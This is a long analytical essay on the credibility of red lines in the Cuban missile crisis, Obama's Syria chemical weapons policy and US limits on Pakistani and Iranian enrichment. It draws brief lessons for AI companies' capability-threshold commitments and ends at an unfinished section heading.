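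The window closes because each quiet day is evidence that no punishment is coming. In an example with invented numbers, Khrushchev thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Kennedy is willing to attack, and a 30 per cent chance that a willing president would attack on any given day. The chance of an attack on the first day is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent. After three days without one, Khrushchev should put the chance that Kennedy is willing at 34 per cent, and the chance of an attack the next day at 10 per cent. After a week, those figures are 11 and 3 per cent. A declarer can slow this decline by visibly preparing to act, as Kennedy did by assembling an invasion force. In Cuba, delay also made an attack more dangerous for the United States, because Soviet crews were getting more missiles ready to fire.

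Soviet records fit this pattern fairly well. The CWIHP Bulletin, a journal of Cold War history, published translated notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings. On 22 October, before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev feared an attack on Cuba that could end in a big war. On 26 October he offered to withdraw the missiles if the Americans promised not to invade. By the 27th he doubted that they would attack, since they hadn't yet, and he also demanded that they remove their missiles from Turkey. He settled within a day of the news about the U-2.

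It is uncertain how much the U-2 shootdown contributed to the Soviet withdrawal. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that it alarmed his father, but Altman notes that Khrushchev gave it less weight in his own memoirs. Khrushchev also had reason to worry that his officers were firing without orders, which is different from fearing punishment. He also secured the removal of the American missiles from Turkey, though only in secret. Altman says that American brinkmanship and the concession on Turkey both contributed to the withdrawal, and that he is adding neglected elements to the history rather than replacing it.

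The timing depends on when the violator learns that someone has noticed. Soviet missiles had been in Cuba for weeks before Kennedy spoke, but as long as Khrushchev believed they were hidden, he had little reason to fear retaliation. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days, giving himself time to think before Khrushchev learned of it. George, Hall and Simons recount in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* that Kennedy later doubted he would have chosen as prudently if forced to act in the first 24 hours.

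A violator also has to believe that backing down will prevent the punishment, because a target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to concede. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The art of coercion*. Kennedy's promise not to invade was therefore as necessary to the bargain as the threat. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, applied similar reasoning to the Russian troops then massing near Ukraine. They opposed imposing sanctions before an invasion and wanted Washington to make clear that sanctions would be heaviest if Russia invaded and lightest if it didn't. Altman also sees a window of credibility in the 2013 deal in which Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

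### Clear demands and vague consequences

Altman also found that declarers often do best when they state the demand clearly and leave the consequence vague. Unclear demands invite opponents to take whatever the wording doesn't cover. For his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman examined every case since 1918 in which a state seized land without first obtaining agreement. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

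Some limits are clear without anyone declaring them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents who can't negotiate tend to stop at places both recognise as special, such as a river, a national border, or the difference between using no nuclear weapons and using one. Other lines exist only because someone announced them, and Altman's advice about clear demands applies to these. Anti-aircraft missiles were fairly easy to tell from ground-to-ground missiles, but "significant offensive capability" had no natural boundary.

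A vague consequence lets whoever drew the red line choose a response once the facts are known. Early in the crisis Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured a surprise air strike followed by an invasion, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. If he had promised an air strike in September, he would have found it much harder to settle for a blockade. A vague threat also makes it hard for the opponent to judge in advance whether a violation is worth the punishment.

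Kennedy didn't always follow this pattern. In his 22 October address, he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response". Schelling, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, called the statement unusually deliberate and solemn. It was explicit about both the trigger and the response, and nobody crossed the line. Being specific makes more sense when the declarer is certain to respond and wants the other side to be certain too.

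Researchers disagree about how much vagueness weakens a threat. In *Statements of Resolve*, McManus ranks statements that mention consequences as stronger than those that only make demands. Snyder and Borghard treat vague demands and vague consequences alike, as ways for leaders to keep their options open. Altman separates the two, citing data on threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. The demand was specific in 74 per cent of these threats, which succeeded more often than the rest. The consequence was specific in 47 per cent. He calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. It supports clear demands, but the 47 per cent figure shows only that vague consequences are common, not that they work better.

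### How far the findings travel

The same few leaders drew and answered all eleven red lines within about two months, so the lines aren't eleven independent tests. Those leaders were also unusually frightened. Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Altman speculates that such fear may lead governments to draw fewer or vaguer lines, enforce them less aggressively and word them more carefully. In a crisis with less at stake, a violator might be much less afraid, which would give the declarer less leverage.

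Altman also measures credibility only within the crisis, not the reputation a country takes into its next dispute. The crisis is a poor guide to reputation anyway, because most observers could not judge the bargain Kennedy actually made. The administration kept the concession on Turkey secret and encouraged what Altman considers an exaggerated story of American victory.

An AI company's promise about its own models lacks the most important condition, a rival to bargain with. If a model crosses one of the company's thresholds and the company does nothing, it gets no concession in return, because it has spared only itself, and it has no reason to fear its own retaliation. Outsiders could still press the company just after a crossing report, when it may find threats of a lawsuit, a new law or the loss of a large customer credible. A regulator could then offer leniency in exchange for independent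 testing, but it would need a believable penalty and would have to act before public attention faded.

The advice about vague consequences doesn't apply to such promises either. Khrushchev had to consider the worst that "the gravest issues" might mean, whereas a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" can choose the least demanding measure that fits the words. The if-then commitments in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment avoid this by specifying the measure in advance. Clear demands are as useful to a company as to a state, but they are harder for a company to write because model capabilities usually improve gradually, with few of Schelling's natural stopping points.

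Reputation also matters more to AI companies than it did in Altman's analysis. Companies apply their thresholds to each new model, so people who saw one crossing go unanswered will remember it when they read the next promise.

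## Syria, 2012 to 2013: small disputed attacks, then a large one

Syria's government repeatedly crossed President Barack Obama's red line on chemical weapons over several months. The Cuban missile crisis offers no evidence about repeated crossings like these, because it ended two weeks after Kennedy learned of the missiles. American officials attributed a series of small attacks in the first half of 2013 to Syria's government and responded by sending more aid to the rebels. After a much larger attack that August, Obama prepared air strikes, and Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

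### What Obama said

Obama drew the red line on 20 August 2012, about seventeen months into Syria's civil war. A reporter had asked whether he might use the military to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, he answered that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this "would change my calculus". A moment later he warned of "enormous consequences" if the weapons were moved or used, without mentioning a quantity.

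Obama never said how much "a whole bunch" was, or what the consequences would be. Nobody could tell from his words whether an army would cross the line by moving its chemical weapons to a safer depot, or by killing ten people with a few chemical shells. In the Cuban case, Kennedy's advisers had at least argued about which weapons to name. Obama was answering a question at a press conference, and he seemed as worried about militants stealing the weapons as about Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, using them.

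The first test came in early December, when the media reported that Syria was moving some of its weapons and preparing them for battle. Obama responded with a new warning that covered only their use. *Evading Invasion*, by Borghard and Snyder, followed the change as it happened. A White House spokesman insisted that the policy had not changed, because "moving around" had meant letting groups such as Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, get the weapons. An unnamed official admitted being "kind of boxed in". By one estimate, securing the weapons would have taken 75,000 ground troops, which neither Obama nor the public wanted to send. Borghard and Snyder, whose scepticism about audience costs was discussed earlier, predicted that the inconsistency would do him little political harm at home.

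### Evidence that was never quite enough

On 25 April 2013 the White House told senators that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Assad's government had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. The British Foreign Office said it had "limited but persuasive information" of chemical weapons use, according to the public radio station WRVO (2013).

The agencies had blood and other samples from people exposed to sarin, but they lacked a reliable chain of custody, the record of who had held each sample between the victim and the laboratory. Brookings' *Source: U.S. Couldn't Nail Down Chemical Weapons Chain of Custody* reports that the blood took two weeks to reach Western hands and that nobody could say for sure who had handled it. Even a sound sample could show only that someone had been exposed to sarin, not where the exposure happened or who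 had released the gas.

In a briefing that day, a White House official told reporters that intelligence assessments alone were not sufficient, and pointed to America's history with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. This was a reasonable worry, since the United States had invaded Iraq ten years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist. But the official also restated the red line to cover the transfer of chemical weapons to terrorists, and their use "when we firmly establish" it. That wording made the standard of proof part of the red line. The simplest way to meet the standard was to send United Nations inspectors, but Assad's government controlled whether they could enter, and it kept them out that spring. On 30 April Obama said that he still didn't know how, when or by whom the weapons had been used, as RFE/RL reported.

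A reporter on the April call cited the Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein's warning that Assad would conclude that limited use of chemical weapons went unpunished. The reporter also asked whether the evidence standard could ever be met in a country at war. The official answered that investigators could still establish the facts with help from allies and the Syrian opposition. The next day, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney* (2013), a reporter asked whether the hedging gave Assad reason to doubt that the United States was serious. Carney said it did not.

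By 13 June the agencies had "high confidence" that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times in the past year. *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, in a war that had by then killed more than 90,000. Rhodes named four of the attacks to reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*. Two took place around Aleppo, on 19 March and 13 April. The other two, north of Homs on 14 May and east of Damascus on 23 May, came after the White House had announced its suspicions. These later attacks show that the announcement didn't stop Syrian forces from using chemical weapons, but they don't prove that American caution encouraged them, since they had used the weapons before the announcement too.

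Once the administration accepted that Assad had crossed the line, the vagueness of Obama's threat gave it another way to avoid a confrontation. Obama had said that the use of chemical weapons would change his calculus, and Rhodes wrote that it had. The change was more aid for the opposition, including military support for the rebels' Supreme Military Council that Rhodes declined to detail. He said there had been no decision to impose a no-fly zone. Obama had literally kept his word, but more aid for the rebels doesn't seem to have frightened Assad. Kennedy's equally vague threat had also left him free to choose a blockade over an air strike, but the blockade still frightened Khrushchev.

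### Ghouta and the turn to Congress

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying nerve agent hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* gave a preliminary count of 1,429 dead, including at least 426 children. It reported that three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning in under three hours. It also cited satellite detections of rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first social media reports of a chemical attack, and a US intercept of a senior official confirming that the government had used chemical weapons.

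The evidence still had gaps. *In shadow of Iraq US has high confidence Syria carried out chemical attack* (Reuters, 2013) noted that the published assessment contained no clear evidence that Assad had personally ordered the attack, and no physiological evidence confirming what had killed the victims. The White House was now ready to act before it could publish any samples, although in April it had waited despite having them. The scale of the attack explains much of the difference. A few casualties in a battle leave few witnesses and several possible culprits, while a barrage on several suburbs at once leaves thousands of witnesses, and American officials had never seen the rebels carry out anything like it. Small violations are therefore harder to attribute as well as easier to tolerate, and whoever declares a red line and insists on certainty may get it only after a very large violation.

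On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to authorise it. He said the operation was "not time-sensitive", according to the text published by Small Wars Journal. The British parliament had voted two days earlier against taking part.

*Obama, Congress, and Audience Costs* (Burns and Stravers, 2020) argues that Obama asked Congress to authorise a strike because he expected it to refuse and take the blame for backing down. He had bombed Libya in 2011 without asking, and in 2014 he began bombing the extremist group Islamic State without a new authorisation. By one account he told advisers that "everyone will see they have no votes". When he addressed the country on 10 September 2013, he repeatedly mentioned the unpopular wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which was odd if he was trying to win votes for a strike.

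Burns and Stravers also use polls, which are weaker evidence. Obama's overall approval hardly moved between early September and early October, falling 4 points among Republicans and rising 3 among Democrats. Approval of Congress fell from 19 per cent in early September to 9 per cent in November, which they take as a sign that the blame had shifted. But the sixteen-day federal government shutdown that October, which happened because Congress hadn't passed a budget, seems a likelier reason for the fall.

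The threat could have hurt Obama politically even though his approval rating stayed flat. The Monkey Cage's *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), a post on a political science blog, proposes a different test: whether a leader would have preferred never to have made the threat. By that test the threat probably left Obama worse off, since without it he could have stayed out of Syria and faced far less criticism. The post also points out a contradiction in common advice to presidents, who are told never to draw a line they won't enforce and never to use force merely to keep their word. If presidents followed the second rule strictly, other governments would learn nothing from their red lines.

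### The disarmament deal

On 9 September John Kerry, the secretary of state, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea and persuaded him to agree. Syria admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, and listed its stocks for inspectors. The last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it declared left the country in June 2014.

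The deal fits the "window of credibility" that Altman found in Cuba, because Assad conceded while he still feared an attack. After the spring attacks, the White House had pressed for inspectors to be given access, but it had never offered to call off a strike if Assad gave up his weapons, and he had little reason to expect a strike at that stage.

Defenders of Obama's choice compare the deal with what the planned strikes would have achieved. In *The President Blinked* (Taddonio, 2015), former Pentagon official Derek Chollet says that the bombing would not have destroyed a high percentage of the chemical weapons. In *Reassessing Obama's Syria red line ten years later* (2023), DePetris doubts that a strike would have changed Assad's behaviour or the course of the war. Later events give some support to the view that punishment alone would not have stopped the attacks. In April 2017, after a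 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, President Donald Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on a Syrian airbase. A year later Assad's forces used chlorine in Douma, another suburb of Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria again.

The same attacks also show that Syria had kept some of its chemical weapons programme despite the deal, or rebuilt it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, spent years asking about gaps in Syria's declaration. Its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, almost three years after the last declared weapons left the country. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might be connected with the programme, several times the number his government had declared. *Fighting for Credibility*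 (Harvey and Mitton, 2016) explains that Syria also didn't have to declare chlorine or give it up, because it has many industrial uses, though using it as a weapon is illegal.

Taddonio adds that extremist groups gained support by promising Syrians the protection from Assad that the United States hadn't given them. Even so, the deal probably did more good than the strikes would have, because it removed most of a large arsenal from a country that was falling apart, which bombing could not have done. Obama's handling of the small attacks that spring is easier to criticize, because a clearer response might have made the large attack less likely.

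### Whether a retreat damages a reputation

Many critics said that Obama had damaged American credibility well beyond Syria. Some blamed the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Obama replied in a 2016 interview with *The Atlantic* that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and nobody doubted that it was willing to use force. Two cases are too few to settle whether backing down in one dispute damages a country's credibility in others, but political scientists have studied that question for decades.

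Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press are the best-known sceptics. According to E-International Relations, both had argued in May 2013, Press in an article with Jennifer Lind, that ignoring the early attacks had probably not given the United States a reputation for weakness. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes Mercer's summary of his evidence, which comes from crises before the First World War and before and during the Korean War. Leaders in these crises worried a lot about their reputations, often mistakenly. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, for instance, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake.

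Mercer's explanation is psychological. When an opponent backs down, people tend to attribute it to circumstances, such as a weak military position that week, so they don't expect the opponent to back down again. When an opponent stands firm, which people don't want, they attribute it to the opponent's character. A country can therefore earn a reputation among its enemies for toughness but not for weakness.

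Press studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found no evidence that either group based its predictions on whether the other side had backed down before. Both groups considered how strong the opponent was and how much it cared about the dispute. He concluded that countries waste lives and money when they fight to protect a record of keeping commitments.

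*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that the sceptics missed reputation's effects by looking for them in what officials said during crises. If a country gives way, others may conclude that it cares little about the issue. By the next crisis, that conclusion is part of what everyone believes about the country's interests, so officials don't need to mention the episode it came from. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colony. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no trace of this reasoning. Reputation should also have its main effect before a crisis, on whether anyone starts a dispute at all.

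The researchers used data on 2,332 military disputes between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats and shows of force. They gave a country a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. Each retreat counted fully in the next year and a tenth less each year after that, until it dropped out after a decade. They then tested whether countries with worse reputations faced more challenges, allowing for military strength, alliances, type of government, distance and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

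A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. Part of this increase came from the same opponent challenging it again, but when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded that opponent, the risk from other countries was still about 60 per cent higher. A change of leader made no measurable difference. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

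These are correlations, and a country that gives way may have weaknesses that its rivals can see but that aren't recorded in the data. The first estimate was about two and a half times the risk, and it shrank once the researchers allowed for how often a country got into disputes, so other missing factors could shrink it further. It's also unclear whether the United States yielded in 2013, because it didn't attack but Syria made the concession.

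Harvey and Mitton argue, against the critics, that reputation is why the deal happened. The United States had few interests in Syria and little appetite for a war there. If power and interests were all that mattered, as Press holds, Assad should have dismissed the threat. They argue that he gave in because he and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, remembered Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya, and couldn't be sure that a small strike would stay small. (NATO had bombed Serbia for 78 days over Kosovo.) Unlike Burns and Stravers, they think the request to Congress strengthened the threat, because a Senate committee backed a resolution allowing up to 90 days of strikes.

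Harvey and Mitton's evidence from the earlier wars is fairly good. In late 1998 an American envoy warned Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, that he faced heavy bombing over Kosovo. Milosevic, who had seen NATO set deadlines and let them pass, answered that he was sure it would be "very polite". For Syria, they have no record of what Assad or Putin thought, so they infer it from the outcome. They also blame the earlier attacks, eleven by their count, on Assad's belief that the United States wouldn't respond. In their account, American reputation therefore explains both why he used the weapons and why he gave them up. Both could be true, since a threat can seem empty until the other side moves its ships. But they concede that a researcher who doesn't fix in advance how much each factor counts could explain almost any result this way.

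The two camps have moved closer together than their public arguments suggest. A sceptic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States has to intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. Harvey and Mitton agree that fighting solely for reputation is foolish. The most defensible reading is that a retreat mainly affects later disputes that resemble the first. Obama's retreat would then have affected further chemical attacks in Syria much more than the dispute over Crimea. This is uncomfortable for an AI company, because it has to apply its thresholds again to each new model, and appointing a new chief executive may not erase its record.

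### What happened to the ban on chemical weapons

Obama's red line was based on a much older rule. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use poison gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making or keeping it. The rule can survive even if a president's threat to enforce it fails, so the damage to each should be assessed separately.

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) pays close attention to how governments talk about gas, including when they use it. A violator that denies the act, or blames someone else, shows that it expects others to hold it to the rule. Iraq gassed Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s and suffered little for it at the time, but governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature within five years of the war's end. By that standard, Syria's behaviour was reassuring in one respect, because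 Assad's government never claimed a right to use sarin. It denied the attacks, and Russia blamed the rebels.

In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over a rule's application from disputes over its validity. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the rule but argues about whether it covers the case or what it requires them to do. Such arguments can even strengthen a rule, because the parties keep restating it and may agree on a clearer version. In a dispute over validity, someone denies that the rule deserves obedience at all. If many others join in, they have less and less reason to obey the rule or to punish those who don't.

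The poisoning of Sergei Skripal fits this account well. Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, fell ill with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Russia denied any involvement. More than twenty countries together expelled well over a hundred Russian diplomats. In November 2019 the members of the convention added Novichoks to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, the first such change since the treaty came into force. Russia joined the consensus while still denying that it had broken the ban.

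The reaction was milder when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in August 2020. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute, but no comparable wave of expulsions followed. Navalny was a Russian citizen poisoned in Russia, which may explain some of the difference. Governments may also have been getting used to such attacks.

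The dispute over how to apply the chemical weapons ban in Syria went on for years. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed Assad's government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW's members responded in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The dispute led to better procedures for deciding who had broken the ban, but chlorine attacks had continued for years in the meantime, mostly without any military response. More recently, the United States, Germany and the Netherlands have accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers, which Russia denies.

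Denials may therefore preserve a rule on paper while doing little for the people it is meant to protect. The American hesitation of spring 2013 was also a dispute over how to apply the ban. Nobody in Washington questioned the ban itself, and demanding better evidence probably didn't weaken it. But Syrian forces carried out at least two more attacks while the United States gathered that evidence.

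AI companies can dispute a threshold's application, by saying their model falls short of it, or its validity, by saying no company should have to pause while its rivals carry on. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, the second argument should weaken the threshold more. But the ban on chemical weapons was better established than AI thresholds are. By 2013 it had almost ninety years of history, a treaty that nearly every country had joined, and an organisation with its own inspectors and laboratories. A young rule without any of these may not survive as many arguments over whether it applies.

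## Nuclear limits in Pakistan and Iran, and the 1979 Vela flash

Kennedy and Obama drew red lines against acts, Kennedy against sending missiles to Cuba and Obama against using nerve gas. A limit on uranium enrichment is closer to an AI capability threshold, because it restricts an ability that a state builds up gradually and can describe as peaceful. The United States set such a limit for Pakistan in 1984 and kept sending aid after its own intelligence agencies estimated that Pakistan had far exceeded it. Israel and the United States disagreed for years about the limit for Iran, and in 2025 both bombed Iran while its known enrichment was still below weapons grade. A satellite signal from 1979 raises a different problem, because it looked like a secret nuclear test but the American government never settled whether it was one.

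### Four flaws that a proliferator can exploit

Altman and Miller examine how a state seeking nuclear weapons can make progress without triggering the punishment threatened for crossing a red line. They name four flaws that allow this: a red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

When a limit is arbitrary, a position just over it looks much like one just under it. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use. In November 2016, inspectors found that Iran had about 100 kilograms more than that. Nobody was going to abandon the deal over such a small excess, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad.

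Arbitrary lines invite salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to be worth a fight. In Schelling's example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parent is shouting not to swim out of sight. Altman found only a few cases since 1918 in which one state took another's land slice by slice. The method suits nuclear programmes better, because they advance gradually.

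An imprecise line leaves it unclear what is forbidden. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what that meant, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. Under that interpretation, Israel could build bombs without breaking its promise.

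Whoever declares an unverifiable red line can't tell when somebody crosses it. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, points out that much of the work on a bomb takes place on computers and in small workshops, and that outsiders may not learn of it until long after it has ended. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and the United States learned its extent only after defeating Iraq in 1991.

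A red line that covers only one route to a capability leaves other routes open. A state can make a nuclear bomb from enriched uranium or from plutonium extracted from used reactor fuel. In the 1970s the United States pressed France not to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and France eventually backed out. By then Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta.

Fixing one flaw in a red line often makes another worse. A ban on nuclear tests is precise and has an obvious boundary, but a state can build an arsenal without testing. Banning "weapons capability" instead covers every route to a bomb, but governments disagree about where capability begins. Altman and Miller also warn that a flaw in a line didn't necessarily cause its violation. Pakistan illustrates this, since the United States had a fairly precise limit and fairly good intelligence, and still didn't act.

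### Pakistan and the 5 per cent limit

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent.

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's administration discovered the plant at Kahuta and suspended aid to Pakistan, as a 1976 law required. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States then needed Pakistan to channel aid to the Afghan resistance. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes how President Ronald Reagan worked with Congress to waive the law for several years.

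In 1982 Reagan warned Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that he would cut aid if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a bomb. By that December, Secretary of State George Shultz was telling Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

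The 1982 conditions didn't cover enrichment, the route Pakistan was taking. In the summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent. Officials in Washington wanted that in writing, together with a warning about what would follow if he broke his word. They argued over the warning in documents published in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015). The Pentagon wanted to say that a breach would have "the gravest impact", much as Kennedy had warned of "the gravest issues" over Cuba. Kenneth Adelman, head of the government's arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because he thought vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even while Pakistan stockpiled weapons.

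Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 came closer to the Pentagon's position. He told Zia that enrichment above 5 per cent "would have the same significance" as the steps they had already discussed, and the same implications for the two countries' security relationship. He didn't say that aid would stop, though later accounts sometimes describe the letter as a threat to cut it off, which is what Adelman had wanted.

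Zia answered in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb, but he didn't mention the 5 per cent limit. Reagan's officials were already losing track of the limit, which a White House memo gave as 3 per cent. Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at the State Department, thought the commitment was in good shape, and the deputy national security adviser, John Poindexter, noted that he had "tried to disabuse him of this warm feeling". The following March, the administration told Congress it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 air-to-air missiles.

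Vagueness had served Kennedy well because Khrushchev feared the worst it could mean. Zia probably feared much less, since he knew how badly Washington needed him. In a September 1985 assessment, the CIA predicted that Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up the nuclear work if the United States cut aid.

### A crossing that Washington believed in and did not punish

In July 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who had been trying to buy beryllium for bombs and a special steel for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The arrest made a second law relevant, an amendment by Congressman Stephen Solarz that required the United States to cut aid to any government that illegally sought American goods for a nuclear weapon.

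Armacost flew to Pakistan a few weeks later. He told Zia that, according to American information, Kahuta had enriched uranium to more than 90 per cent. Zia laughed off the charge and said that the United States would have to accept his word.

American officials largely agreed on the facts. Adelman wrote that Pakistan was already violating the enrichment limit and that doing nothing would further damage the president's credibility. The State Department objected because talks with Moscow on a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan had reached a critical stage, and it feared that a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's negotiating position.

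On 17 December 1987, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. A 1985 law made aid depend on that certification. It covered possession of a device but not enrichment, so Reagan could sign it while Kahuta was producing bomb-grade uranium. In January 1988, he accepted that the Solarz amendment applied and waived it in the same decision.

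Congressman Jim Leach had predicted this at a hearing in July, saying that the amendment left the administration so little room that it was almost certain to waive the penalty on national security grounds. A severe, automatic consequence can therefore be less of a threat than it looks, because everyone can see that the declarer will want to avoid imposing it. Leach suggested partial sanctions. Adelman proposed offering a waiver only if Pakistan accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5 per cent. His successor, Norman Wulf, suggested holding back some equipment, such as radar aircraft, until enrichment came down, and an unknown reader wrote "NO" beside the paragraph. Reagan obtained a promise that Pakistan would tighten control of its purchasing in the United States, which was much less than Adelman had hoped for.

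Aid continued until October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush declined to sign the certificate. The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. The timing suggests that Bush enforced the law only because doing so would now do little harm to US interests, but it doesn't prove this, because Pakistan's programme had probably advanced too.

The United States had more success with its warning against testing. Pakistan didn't test until May 1998, after India had done so. A test is much easier to detect than enrichment, and after one, no president could have certified that Pakistan had no bomb. That may have made the warning more believable, although Pakistan also had less reason to test while it could get what it wanted without doing so.

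### Two lines for Iran

The American and Israeli governments both said they would stop Iran from going nuclear, but they set the line at different stages. President Obama's line was "no nuclear weapon", while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and many American hawks wanted "no nuclear weapons capability". Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to an implicit assumption in Netanyahu's position, that having a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, is equivalent to having the weapon. If that is right, a government that waits for a test or an assembled device will act too late. But Obama's line leaves more time than the hawks supposed if designing and building a working bomb is hard.

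The choice of red line also depended on military strength. Lebovic explains that Israel lacked the heavy bombs and refuelling aircraft to destroy deeply buried sites, so it wanted a line that Iran would reach while Israel could still destroy the sites. The United States could wait longer. *The Thin Red Line* (Tandler, 2012) says the US administration treated enrichment to 90 per cent as a possible indicator of a crossing but did not make it the line.

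Netanyahu tried to make the limit precise at the United Nations in September 2012. He drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb to show that Iran must stop before it had enough medium-enriched uranium, at about 20 per cent, for one weapon. Common estimates put that amount at around 240 kilograms.

Iran stayed under Netanyahu's limit, partly by turning some of its 20 per cent uranium into reactor fuel. But the limit didn't cover centrifuges, and Iran kept installing them until it had almost 20,000. Lebovic argues that more centrifuges were at least as dangerous as more 20 per cent uranium, since they could eventually supply a whole arsenal. He also notes the risk that any state that knows exactly where a line is can move right up to it.

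The 2015 deal replaced these competing lines with a long list of limits, including a 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment for fifteen years. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the cap in stages, passing 3.67 per cent in the summer of 2019 and reaching 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. It usually presented these steps as reversible responses to sanctions or sabotage.

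The enrichment percentages are a poor measure of how much work remained. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Removing another 105 takes it to 20 per cent, 23 more to 60 per cent, and a last 4 to 90 per cent. The actual effort is less concentrated in the early steps, because real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but a plant that has reached 60 per cent has still done well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

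By mid-2022, when Netanyahu was briefly out of office, Iran had more than enough medium-enriched uranium to pass the line on his drawing, but no air strike followed. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* had argued that repeatedly shifting a red line badly damages the credibility of the government that set it. Israel's record on Iran up to that point supports the argument, though the events of 2025 complicate it.

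### A line at 90 per cent, and the loss of inspection

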